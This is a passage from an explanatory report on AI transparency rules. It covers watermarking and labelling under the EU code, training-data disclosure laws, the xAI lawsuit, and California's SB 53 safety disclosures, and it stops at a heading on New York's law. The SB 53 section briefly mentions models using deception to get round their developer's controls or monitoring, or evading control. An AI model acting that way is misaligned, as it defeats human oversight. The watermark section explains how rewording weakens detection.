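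Developers who sign the code agree to mark most content with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, one technique is enough for free-form text, which cannot carry metadata, and for generators inside physical products that keep the output from leaving the device. Text shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, needs no watermark. Signatories must also provide a detection tool, which is free for most users. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a journalist checking a suspicious picture does not have to try each company's detector in turn. Deployers who sign must place labels where people will see them when they first encounter the content, and can use an EU icon that distinguishes fully AI-generated content from content that AI has modified.

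By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed. Of these, 103 signed the developers' section and 219 the deployers' section, with some signing both. The developers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney had not signed. The law still applies to them, but companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate and can expect more questions from the authorities.

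Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that the code arrived before any widely accepted benchmark for marking AI-generated content. Developers will at first rely on their own tests. A company could truthfully report that its watermark passed its own tests, but outsiders could not compare it with a rival's.

### How a mark works and how it gets lost

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content. To sign it, the generator computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then writes a statement that AI made the picture, adds the hash and the time, and signs all of this with a secret key. Anyone can then use software to check the signature with the matching public key and to check that the picture still matches the hash. If both checks succeed, the statement came from the holder of the secret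 key and the picture has not changed since it was signed. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only existing technology that fits the code's description.

Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the old metadata, and many websites discard metadata when someone uploads a picture. So a valid signature is good evidence that AI made a picture, but a missing signature is not evidence that a person made it.

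A watermark is embedded in the content itself. In a picture, it can be a pattern of tiny changes spread over many pixels. This pattern can survive a screenshot, though compression and cropping may weaken it. OpenAI combines C2PA metadata with SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind.

In text there are no pixels to adjust, so the watermark has to influence the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a method that works as follows. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among several candidates. Before each choice, a secret rule uses the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, and the model favours green tokens slightly. A reader notices nothing. A detector that knows the rule counts the green tokens, *G*, in a passage of *T* tokens and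 computes

z = (G − T/2) / (√T / 2)

which measures how far the count lies above what chance would produce. Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If the detector finds 140, *z* is about 5.7, and chance would produce such a result roughly once in a hundred million passages. With only 20 tokens, the same proportion of green, 14 out of 20, would occur by chance about once in 17 passages. This is why it makes sense for the code to exempt short texts.

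Ordinary rewriting also weakens the mark. If someone rewords half of the 200-token passage and the new words are green only as often as expected by chance, the count falls to about 120. Unmarked text reaches that count about once in 350 passages, so a university that treated a count of 120 as proof would wrongly accuse about 100 students for every 35,000 honest essays it checked. The method also can do little to favor green words where only one next word is natural, as in a quotation.

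*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that experts reject some critics' claim that watermarks make AI writing worse. Unreliable detection is a more serious problem. The law firm PLMJ notes that the code restricts less reliable tools, including detectors for watermarks in free-form text, to specialists. An ordinary reader who wonders whether AI wrote an article will usually have to rely on the publisher's label or somebody else's check.

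### China, South Korea and California

Other governments combine the same tools differently, and differ most in what they require of platforms. China requires generators to add hidden metadata, and visible labels where content could confuse the public. Platforms must look for that metadata and tell viewers whether content is AI-made, possibly AI-made or suspected of being so, depending on the evidence. South Korea requires businesses that offer AI products to tell users in advance that a product uses generative AI, label its output, and make the label clear when the output is hard to tell from reality. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden disclosure, offer users a visible one and provide a free detector. The act does not cover text. From January 2027, California will also require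 large platforms to show users the origin data that they find in files. In the EU, Article 50 places no duty on platforms that merely host content, though the very largest platforms have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act to reduce risks from deceptive content.

### Whether people trust those who disclose

The argument that requirements build trust assumes that people's trust rises as the systems they encounter improve. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) tested a similar premise in 13 experiments. Participants judged professors, managers, analysts, designers, investment funds and others, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use. Trust fell by about 16% for a professor who used AI in grading and by about 20% for a graphic designer.

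Schilke and Reimann found that participants trusted people less when those people disclosed using AI. Changing the wording of the disclosure did not remove the effect, which was weaker but still present among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to legitimacy, because people felt that someone who used AI was departing from the proper way of doing the job. However, participants trusted people even less when a third party exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves.

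Lower trust may be the right response to disclosure. A student who hears nothing about AI probably assumes that the professor read the essay. If that is false, the student's trust was too high, and disclosure corrects it. The effect is smaller among people who think AI is accurate, which fits this explanation because they have less reason to worry about the grade.

Correcting a false belief cannot be the whole explanation, because trust also fell when participants already knew that AI was involved. The experiments also varied the disclosure rather than the competence of the person making it, so they don't show that participants were responding to quality. If the bank improves its chatbot and then labels it as AI for the first time, the baker may well trust it less than before. The last premise therefore does not hold as a general rule, at least in the short term. Most participants were judging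 strangers in brief scenarios, and a client who has used the same designer for years might react differently.

### Whether labels change what people believe

Labeling messages as AI-generated seems to lower people's opinion of whoever discloses the AI use more than it protects them from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI model had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect persuasion, judgments of accuracy or willingness to share the messages.

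*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines with no human supervision, which supports the EU's decision to offer separate icons for generated and modified content.

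The two results may differ because the material differs. A reader can weigh an argument for paying athletes without knowing who made it, but has to take a headline largely on trust. Video may be harder to discount than either. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, showed participants a fake confession to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still let the video influence their judgment of the person's guilt after a warning, including some who believed the warning. A label on a deepfake can be prominent, truthful and understood and still not undo the harm to the person depicted.

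### What people infer from a missing label

When some items carry labels, people may draw conclusions from the absence of one. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found this with fact-checking warnings on headlines. Participants who saw no warnings were willing to share 29.8% of false headlines. Another group, who saw warnings on some of the false headlines, were willing to share 16.1% of those with a warning and 36.2% of those without.

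Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU for *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025). Labels on AI-made images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether those claims were true or false. When other images carried labels, people also found false claims with human-made images more credible. Participants seem to have treated the absence of a label as a reason to believe the claim, although a real photograph can accompany a false claim.

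When some AI-made content is labelled, it is reasonable to be somewhat more confident that unlabelled content is human-made. For example, if 50 of 100 items are AI-made and 30 of those are labelled, 20 of the 70 unlabelled items (29%) are still AI-made. An unlabelled item therefore has a 71% chance of being human-made, up from 50% for an item picked at random before labelling. The table assumes that people recognise every labelled item as AI-made and accept items as human-made in exactly these proportions.

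| Items | Taken for human-made, no labels | Taken for human-made, 30 labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 30 AI-made items that receive labels | 15 | 0 |
| 20 AI-made items that do not | 10 | 14 |
| 50 human-made items | 25 | 36 |

People are better informed overall, because they mistake 14 AI-made items for human work rather than 25. But the makers of the 20 unlabelled items deceive more people than before. If those makers are mostly fraudsters, while advertising agencies and newspapers made the labelled items, the total harm could rise even as the number of mistakes falls. People who assume that every unlabelled item is human-made would mistake all 20. Labelling a larger share of AI-made content leaves fewer unlabelled items but makes each of them more convincing.

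### Whether firms have a reason to hide AI use

If disclosing AI use lowers trust, a firm that cares about its reputation has a reason to keep quiet. Suppose, for illustration, that the firm loses 16 points of trust if it discloses and 24 if someone else exposes it. It then loses less trust on average by staying silent, as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. Fines and good detectors make silence less attractive, but a watermark is unlikely to expose a firm that lightly rewrites AI text before publishing it.

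Requiring all companies to disclose their use of AI might keep those that are open about it from losing customers to those that aren't. When disclosure is voluntary, a bank that tells customers they are talking to a chatbot competes with banks that use the same chatbot and say nothing. If all of them must disclose, customers have no reason to prefer the others on that account. The bank would still be at a disadvantage against one whose staff answer every message themselves, but customers who prefer that are entitled to know the difference.

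Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, which suggests that a legal duty to disclose would not prevent the loss of trust. Their experiments do not show how customers would choose in a market where every competitor that uses AI gives the same notice. A duty could lower trust in all AI users and still stop those who would otherwise hide their use from gaining an advantage.

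Article 50 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a general duty to disclose AI use in the case of chatbots, where the exceptions are narrow. In most other work, people can still lose out by disclosing it. A designer who uses AI to draw a logo for a client usually has no duty to label it visibly, so one who mentions it voluntarily may lose work to one who does not. A newspaper can avoid labelling an AI-written article by having an editor review it. This gives the paper a reason to pay for a real review, which may help readers more than a label would, but also a reason to pretend that a review took place. The code of practice asks signatories to document their review process, so an inspector could detect a sham review if the authorities ask for the records.

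## What developers must publish about models and training data

People can learn from a notice or label that AI is in use, but not whether it works well. A bank choosing a lending model needs to know what data the developer trained it on, how the developer tested it, and which applicants it performs badly for. The bank cannot discover most of this by running the software, so it depends on the developer's documentation.

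### Model cards and datasheets

Researchers proposed standard documents for this purpose before any law required them. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that each dataset come with a datasheet, like those that describe the characteristics and limits of electronic components. A datasheet explains why the dataset's creators made it, how they collected and cleaned the data, whether the people in it consented, and what it is unsuitable for.

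*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, extended the idea to trained models. A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended uses, uses to avoid, and test results by group. Suppose the lending model wrongly rejects 4% of salaried applicants who would have repaid and 11% of self-employed ones. If one applicant in seven is self-employed, the overall rate is 5%, which looks fine. A model card would show the two rates separately.

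Model cards were voluntary, and many developers wrote only the easy parts. In a study published in 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often, although buyers most need to know about evaluation and limitations.

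### Article 53 of the AI Act

In the EU, documentation is now compulsory for general-purpose models. Article 53 of the AI Act gives their developers four duties:

- to keep a technical file on the model's design, training, testing and energy use, and hand it to the authorities on request
- to give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
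- to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for copyright holders who have opted out of having their work mined for data
- to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training

Only the last of these duties requires developers to publish information about the model. If the software company in the lending example builds on someone else's language model, it is entitled to more information than the baker, and the authorities are entitled to more still. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence must still publish the summary, but they are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

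A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, separate from the one on labelling, explains how to meet these duties. Its transparency chapter consists largely of a form covering details such as the model's architecture, size, training data and computing power. The form marks each entry as intended for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories agree to keep the form for ten years and to answer requests from those companies within 14 days. The code encourages them to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require them to.

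According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the European Commission issued a template for the public summary in July 2025, shortly before the duty to publish one began on 2 August, and since August 2026 has been able to fine developers who do not comply. Developers of models that were on the market before the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

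In the template, developers give the rough amount of each type of data and its sources, such as public datasets, licensed collections, scraped websites, users and other AI models. They also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. Some of the answers can be very broad. For text, the middle option covers one billion to ten trillion tokens, a ten-thousandfold range. The section on scraping is more informative, because developers must list the 10% of internet domains from which they scraped the most content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

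### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI that Californians can use, whether or not they pay for it. It covers systems released or substantially changed since January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must address:

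- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a range
- the types of data points
- whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
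- when it was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Systems used only for security, for flying aircraft, or for national defence are exempt. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the law has no exemption for small companies.

Shen and colleagues trace how the bill grew weaker as companies objected that it would expose trade secrets and that its terms were unclear. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges instead of figures, and narrowed the bill from AI in general to generative AI. The last change affects the baker, because a model that only produces a credit score doesn't generate content, so its developer has nothing to publish under AB 2013. It also weakened the bill for one of its supporters,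 the California Labor Federation, which was worried about AI that assesses workers and job applicants.

Nobody has said how detailed a high-level summary must be, and the published ones differ a good deal. OpenAI's is a short document that covers its systems as a group. It lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and gives 2018 as the approximate start of collection. Anthropic's was the most detailed of those that Shen and colleagues examined. In it, the company tries to address every topic in the statute and gives some details of how it acquired and processed its data. A business customer could learn something about Anthropic's methods from this summary, but OpenAI's contains little that isn't true of most large language models. Shen and colleagues consider neither specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

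### What an illustrator can find out

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether a company trained its image generator on her drawings. In its California summary, the company lists public websites as a source, gives 2019 to 2024 as the collection period, and confirms that some of the material is under copyright. Her portfolio has been online since 2020, so the company may have used her drawings, but the same is true for almost every other illustrator with a website.

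The EU summary might help her slightly more. If she posts her work on a large portfolio platform, the platform's domain may be on the list of heavily scraped sites. Her own small website almost certainly won't be, whether or not the company scraped it. Even if the platform is listed, she won't know whether the company kept her pages.

Shen and colleagues call this mismatch the specification gap. Lawmakers say disclosure should protect copyright, privacy and data quality, but the information they require is too general to do this. The researchers distinguish five levels of data transparency, which the table applies to the illustrator.

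| Level | What the developer provides | What the illustrator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources, types of content, processing | That the data included drawings from public websites |
| 1b. Supply chain | Who collected, licensed or labelled the data, and on what terms | Whether the developer had a licence from a platform she uses |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no answer about a particular item | Whether a particular drawing is in the data |
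| 2b. Subset access | Samples or portions of the data | Little, unless her work happens to be in the sample |
| 2c. Full access | The whole dataset | Which of her drawings are in it, if she can search it |

She needs level 2a, and no current law requires it. AB 2013 and the EU template stay within the first level.

It is technically possible to let people check whether their work is in a training dataset. In 2022 the company Spawning opened a website, Have I Been Trained?, where artists could search LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion captioned images on the web. Stability AI had used parts of the index to train its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Spawning could build the tool only because the nonprofit behind LAION-5B had published the index. Publication also allowed David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory to find links to child sexual abuse material in it in 2023. The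 nonprofit then withdrew the index and later released a cleaned version.

Without such access, the illustrator could prompt the generator for pictures like hers. A close copy of one of her drawings would be strong evidence that the model was trained on it, but she would learn little from not finding one, because a model can learn from an image without reproducing it. The developer could give her a yes or no answer, but it might search only for exact copies and miss a cropped or resized version, and only someone with access to the dataset could confirm the answer.

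She could also sue for copyright infringement, since a court can order a developer to open its training data for inspection, as one did in a case against OpenAI. But she would have to file the case before she knew whether the company had copied anything. Even if the inspection showed that it had copied her work, she might not win, because American courts are still working out when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use.

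Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training. If self-employed people make up 10% of the bank's applicants but only 2% of the training records, the developer can give each of their records more than five times the usual weight. A developer can also build a biased model from perfectly representative data. Testing the lending model is therefore a better way than reading about its data to find out whether it treats self-employed applicants fairly.

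### Enforcement and the example of food labels

Advocates of AI documentation often compare it to the nutrition facts on food packaging. Shen and colleagues think the comparison is apt but discouraging. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for labels, later stopped random testing. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue under the federal labelling rules. Competitors can sue over deceptive claims, but doing so is expensive and the outcome is uncertain. The Supreme Court allowed the juice company POM Wonderful to proceed with a case against Coca-Cola, but a jury then sided with Coca-Cola.

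Agencies full of food scientists could not keep vitamin labels accurate, so officials with little expertise in AI will struggle to check a description of trillions of words of training data. Shen and colleagues call this the enforcement gap. AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it and contains no penalty, though California's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor compliance. The state's attorney general would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can use the same law, but only if they lost money because the developer failed to disclose. Any loss the illustrator has comes from the copying of her drawings, not from the missing disclosure.

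Developers who disclose in detail may also give evidence to people who want to sue them. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reports that two publishers and a group of authors have accused the companies behind xAI's model of training it on pirated books. Anthropic settled a case over pirated books for $1.5 billion. At $2,500 per violation, a developer would have to violate the disclosure law 600,000 times to owe as much. A company with something to hide might therefore prefer to break the disclosure law. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose developers, 3% of worldwide turnover, gives a large company more reason to comply, provided the Commission can detect a false or incomplete summary.

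Incomplete disclosures are hard to detect even in court. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* describes a copyright case in which Meta disclosed that it had used nine magazine issues spanning 17 years. The judge said it seemed "rather fanciful" that there were only nine. A summary on a company's website gets far less scrutiny than this disclosure, which went to opponents with lawyers and a strong interest in contradicting it.

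### Whether publication changes what developers do

Even accurate summaries may not improve anything. Shen and colleagues' third gap, the impact gap, is between what people learn from a disclosure and what developers do as a result. Most users won't read the summaries, and those who do may have no better model to switch to. If every good language model was trained on copyrighted news articles, a reader who objects can only stop using language models.

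Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. After US law made sesame a declared allergen, more foods listed it, since companies risk little by reporting an ingredient too often. This left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from. Google takes a similar approach in its California summary, a brief statement covering its generative services from Search to YouTube. It writes that some of its datasets contain personal information and that its datasets "may" include copyrighted material, a claim that is true whatever they contain.

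However, food labels have had better results than these examples suggest. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues found that manufacturers had cut artificial trans fat in labelled products by about 64% and sodium by about 9%. Manufacturers had a substitute for trans fat, and the label gave a single number that journalists and health campaigners could understand. AI developers could meet similar conditions for some facts about training data, such as whether they respected opt-outs, but not easily for "high-level" descriptions that vary from company to company. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend a common format, a single website for all the summaries, and disclosures aimed at journalists, academics and nonprofits who can interpret them for others.

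### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their main model, what it can do, and how people use it. A company gets a point for each indicator on which it discloses enough. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by early December 2026.

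The fall of 17 points overstates the decline in openness. The researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025 and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, all of which scored badly. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only six points, from about 55 to about 49, and some of that must come from the harder indicators. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves and could have missed things that a company would have pointed out.

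Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, while Amazon lost only two, so the new indicators seem unlikely to fully explain the larger drops.

Training data, computing power and the economic effects of models are still among the topics companies disclose least about. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. This matters to buyers because a model trained on the test questions will do better on the test than on new work.

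Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest. They earned around five times as many points as the rest on the resources used to build their models. A plausible reason is that corporate customers can ask for documents before signing a contract and go to a rival if they don't get them, while people using a free chatbot have no such leverage. Companies that signed the EU's code for general-purpose models scored only slightly higher than those that didn't, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. The scores date from before the Commission could impose fines, so they are a poor guide to what the EU's rules will achieve.

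Developers may also document the models they give away better than the ones they sell. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions derived from the AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42. The highest score, 38, went to Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind. OpenAI's two freely downloadable models each scored 31, or 74% of the maximum, while the Transparency Index places OpenAI in a middle group that averaged 36%. The two assessments use different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

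Both exercises count disclosures but don't measure whether they are true or whether the model is any good. Shen and colleagues, some of whom also work on the index, add that it is unclear what each indicator is supposed to achieve. The index is most useful for showing which facts companies withhold when they don't have to publish them.

### Public summaries of medical AI

Medical devices show how documentation works when a regulator does examine the product. In the United States, for example, a company usually has to submit evidence to the FDA before it can sell an AI system that reads X-rays, and the FDA then publishes a summary. In *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues checked 519 summaries of devices cleared between 2021 and 2025 for evidence on six qualities.

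| Quality | Example of evidence that counted | Summaries with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Tests with noisy or missing data | 57.6% |
| Universality | Validation at several hospitals | 33.5% |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians | 26.2% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of patients | 25.0% |
| Traceability | Logs, or records of the model's origin | 8.3% |
| Explainability | Highlighting the part of an image that mattered | 3.5% |

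About a quarter of the summaries had no evidence on any of the six qualities, and none had evidence on all of them. The share reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, but the share reporting on usability fell by more than half. Newer summaries were no more likely than older ones to cover at least three qualities.

These figures are probably too favourable. The researchers started with 1,105 summaries and excluded 586 because they contained no relevant evidence. Counting them raises the share with no evidence from 25% to 65% and lowers the share with evidence on fairness from 25% to 12%.

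A company may have tested its device on different groups of patients without saying so in the public summary, and the FDA sees confidential files that Salih and colleagues did not. The FDA may have good grounds for clearing a device even if its summary is nearly empty. But a hospital choosing between two cleared devices cannot tell from summaries like that which one works better for its own patients. An earlier review of 692 devices, which Salih and colleagues cite, found that only 3.6% of summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the validation data. A hospital in a mostly Black neighbourhood would have to ask the manufacturer or run its own tests.

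### xAI's challenge to the California law

The main legal objections to compulsory documentation are that it exposes trade secrets and that it forces companies to speak. xAI raised both when it sued over California's AB 2013 on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and also argued that the law is unconstitutionally vague. On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case, *xAI v. Bonta*, continues.

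xAI's trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, under which the government may not take private property without compensation. Trade secrets can count as property if they are valuable because others do not know them and their owner has tried to keep them secret. xAI says that rivals could learn from its summary what data to collect. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's argument too abstract. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI never alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual, and it conceded that many companies' datasets overlap.

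The summaries that other developers have published also weaken this claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, observes that if the attorney general accepts documents as general as OpenAI's, xAI can hardly say that compliance would reveal anything valuable. But AB 2013 also covers models released before the law existed, when developers could reasonably expect to keep such facts private, and Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen xAI's case. A legislature could reduce the problem by letting developers withhold secrets, as California does in its law on safety reports for frontier models, but developers would then be the first to decide what counts as secret.

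The speech claim is the more serious one. When a government makes a company publish information, it compels speech, and the First Amendment limits its power to do so. How strictly depends on the kind of speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out three tests that an American court might apply:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually fails.
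- Intermediate scrutiny, or the *Central Hudson* test, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It covers disclosures in commercial speech that are factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, and most disclosure laws survive it.

Bernal decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because customers can use them to compare models. xAI doubted that the summaries had any value to consumers, but he thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could use them. Someone who wants medical information, for instance, might check whether a developer trained its model on medical data. He was inclined to regard the required facts as uncontroversial, but he chose intermediate scrutiny over the lenient test because the Supreme Court has rarely used the lenient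 test outside misleading advertising. He found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning under intermediate scrutiny but had not shown that it was likely to.

Bernal's example is fair, but it supports a narrower law than the one California passed. A user may well care whether a model learned from medical journals, but it is harder to see how anyone would use the date a developer first used a dataset. If the case returns to him, California will have to explain why each of the twelve topics is necessary, and research such as Shen and colleagues' could help xAI argue that high-level summaries achieve little. The state's best reply may be that the summaries matter to businesses as well as consumers. Tech Policy Press' *What data was your AI trained on?* argues this, noting that lawsuits over AI hiring tools are under way and that companies using such tools cannot judge their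 legal risk without some transparency.

xAI argued that the statute is vague because it does not define "dataset" and its list of topics is open-ended. Bernal noted that xAI had used the word throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He thought a list of twelve topics gave fair warning even if it was not exhaustive. He left open whether the law covers models that a company licenses from someone else.

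xAI appealed, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues, but its reasoning could affect other disclosure laws. The same court has already blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate hate speech and misinformation, because it went beyond facts and required them to take positions on contested subjects.

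In November the Ninth Circuit also paused some of California's climate disclosure rules. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the state can require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now not their indirect emissions or climate-related financial risks. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. AB 2013 mostly does this, since a developer can say where its data came from without giving an opinion on whether the data is biased.

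Even if xAI wins in California, Article 53 still requires it to publish a summary for its newer models in Europe. Californians can read that summary too, so once xAI has listed the websites it scraped most heavily, it will struggle to argue that naming its sources in California would reveal a secret.

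## What developers of the most capable models must disclose about safety

A safety disclosure, unlike a training-data summary, explains how the developer assesses the worst harm its model could do and how it tries to limit that harm. The harms are biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, rather than mistakes such as wrongly denying the baker a loan. Because some details would help attackers or rivals, developers publish part of the information and send part to a regulator in confidence.

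California, New York and the EU require developers of the most capable models to make safety disclosures, and Illinois has also enacted a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation.

### California's SB 53

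SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that meets the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which includes operations used for later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, a category set by a $500 million revenue threshold that includes affiliates' revenue.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

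SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. For example, a developer might commit to testing whether each new model helps biology students plan the production of a dangerous virus, and to adding safeguards before release if students do much better with the model than without it. The developer chooses the test, the safeguards and what counts as "much better". The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including risk thresholds, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models and the developer's own use of its models. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

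The developer must also publish a report with each new model. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed and why.

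A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and no public report is due until release. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

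- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test designed to provoke it

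The public will not see these reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. It might show that there were six incidents, but not which companies had them. This could help legislators but does not help the public tell a careful developer from a careless one, even though the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) promotes the law as a way to build public trust.

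SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. The law does not list journalists or outside testers as recipients. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever uses it.

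These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. "Illusion" seems too strong, because other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, although that law mainly covers reports of illegal conduct. An engineer on another team would probably be protected when reporting that the company broke its own framework, but might not be when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

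Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

### New York's RAISE Act

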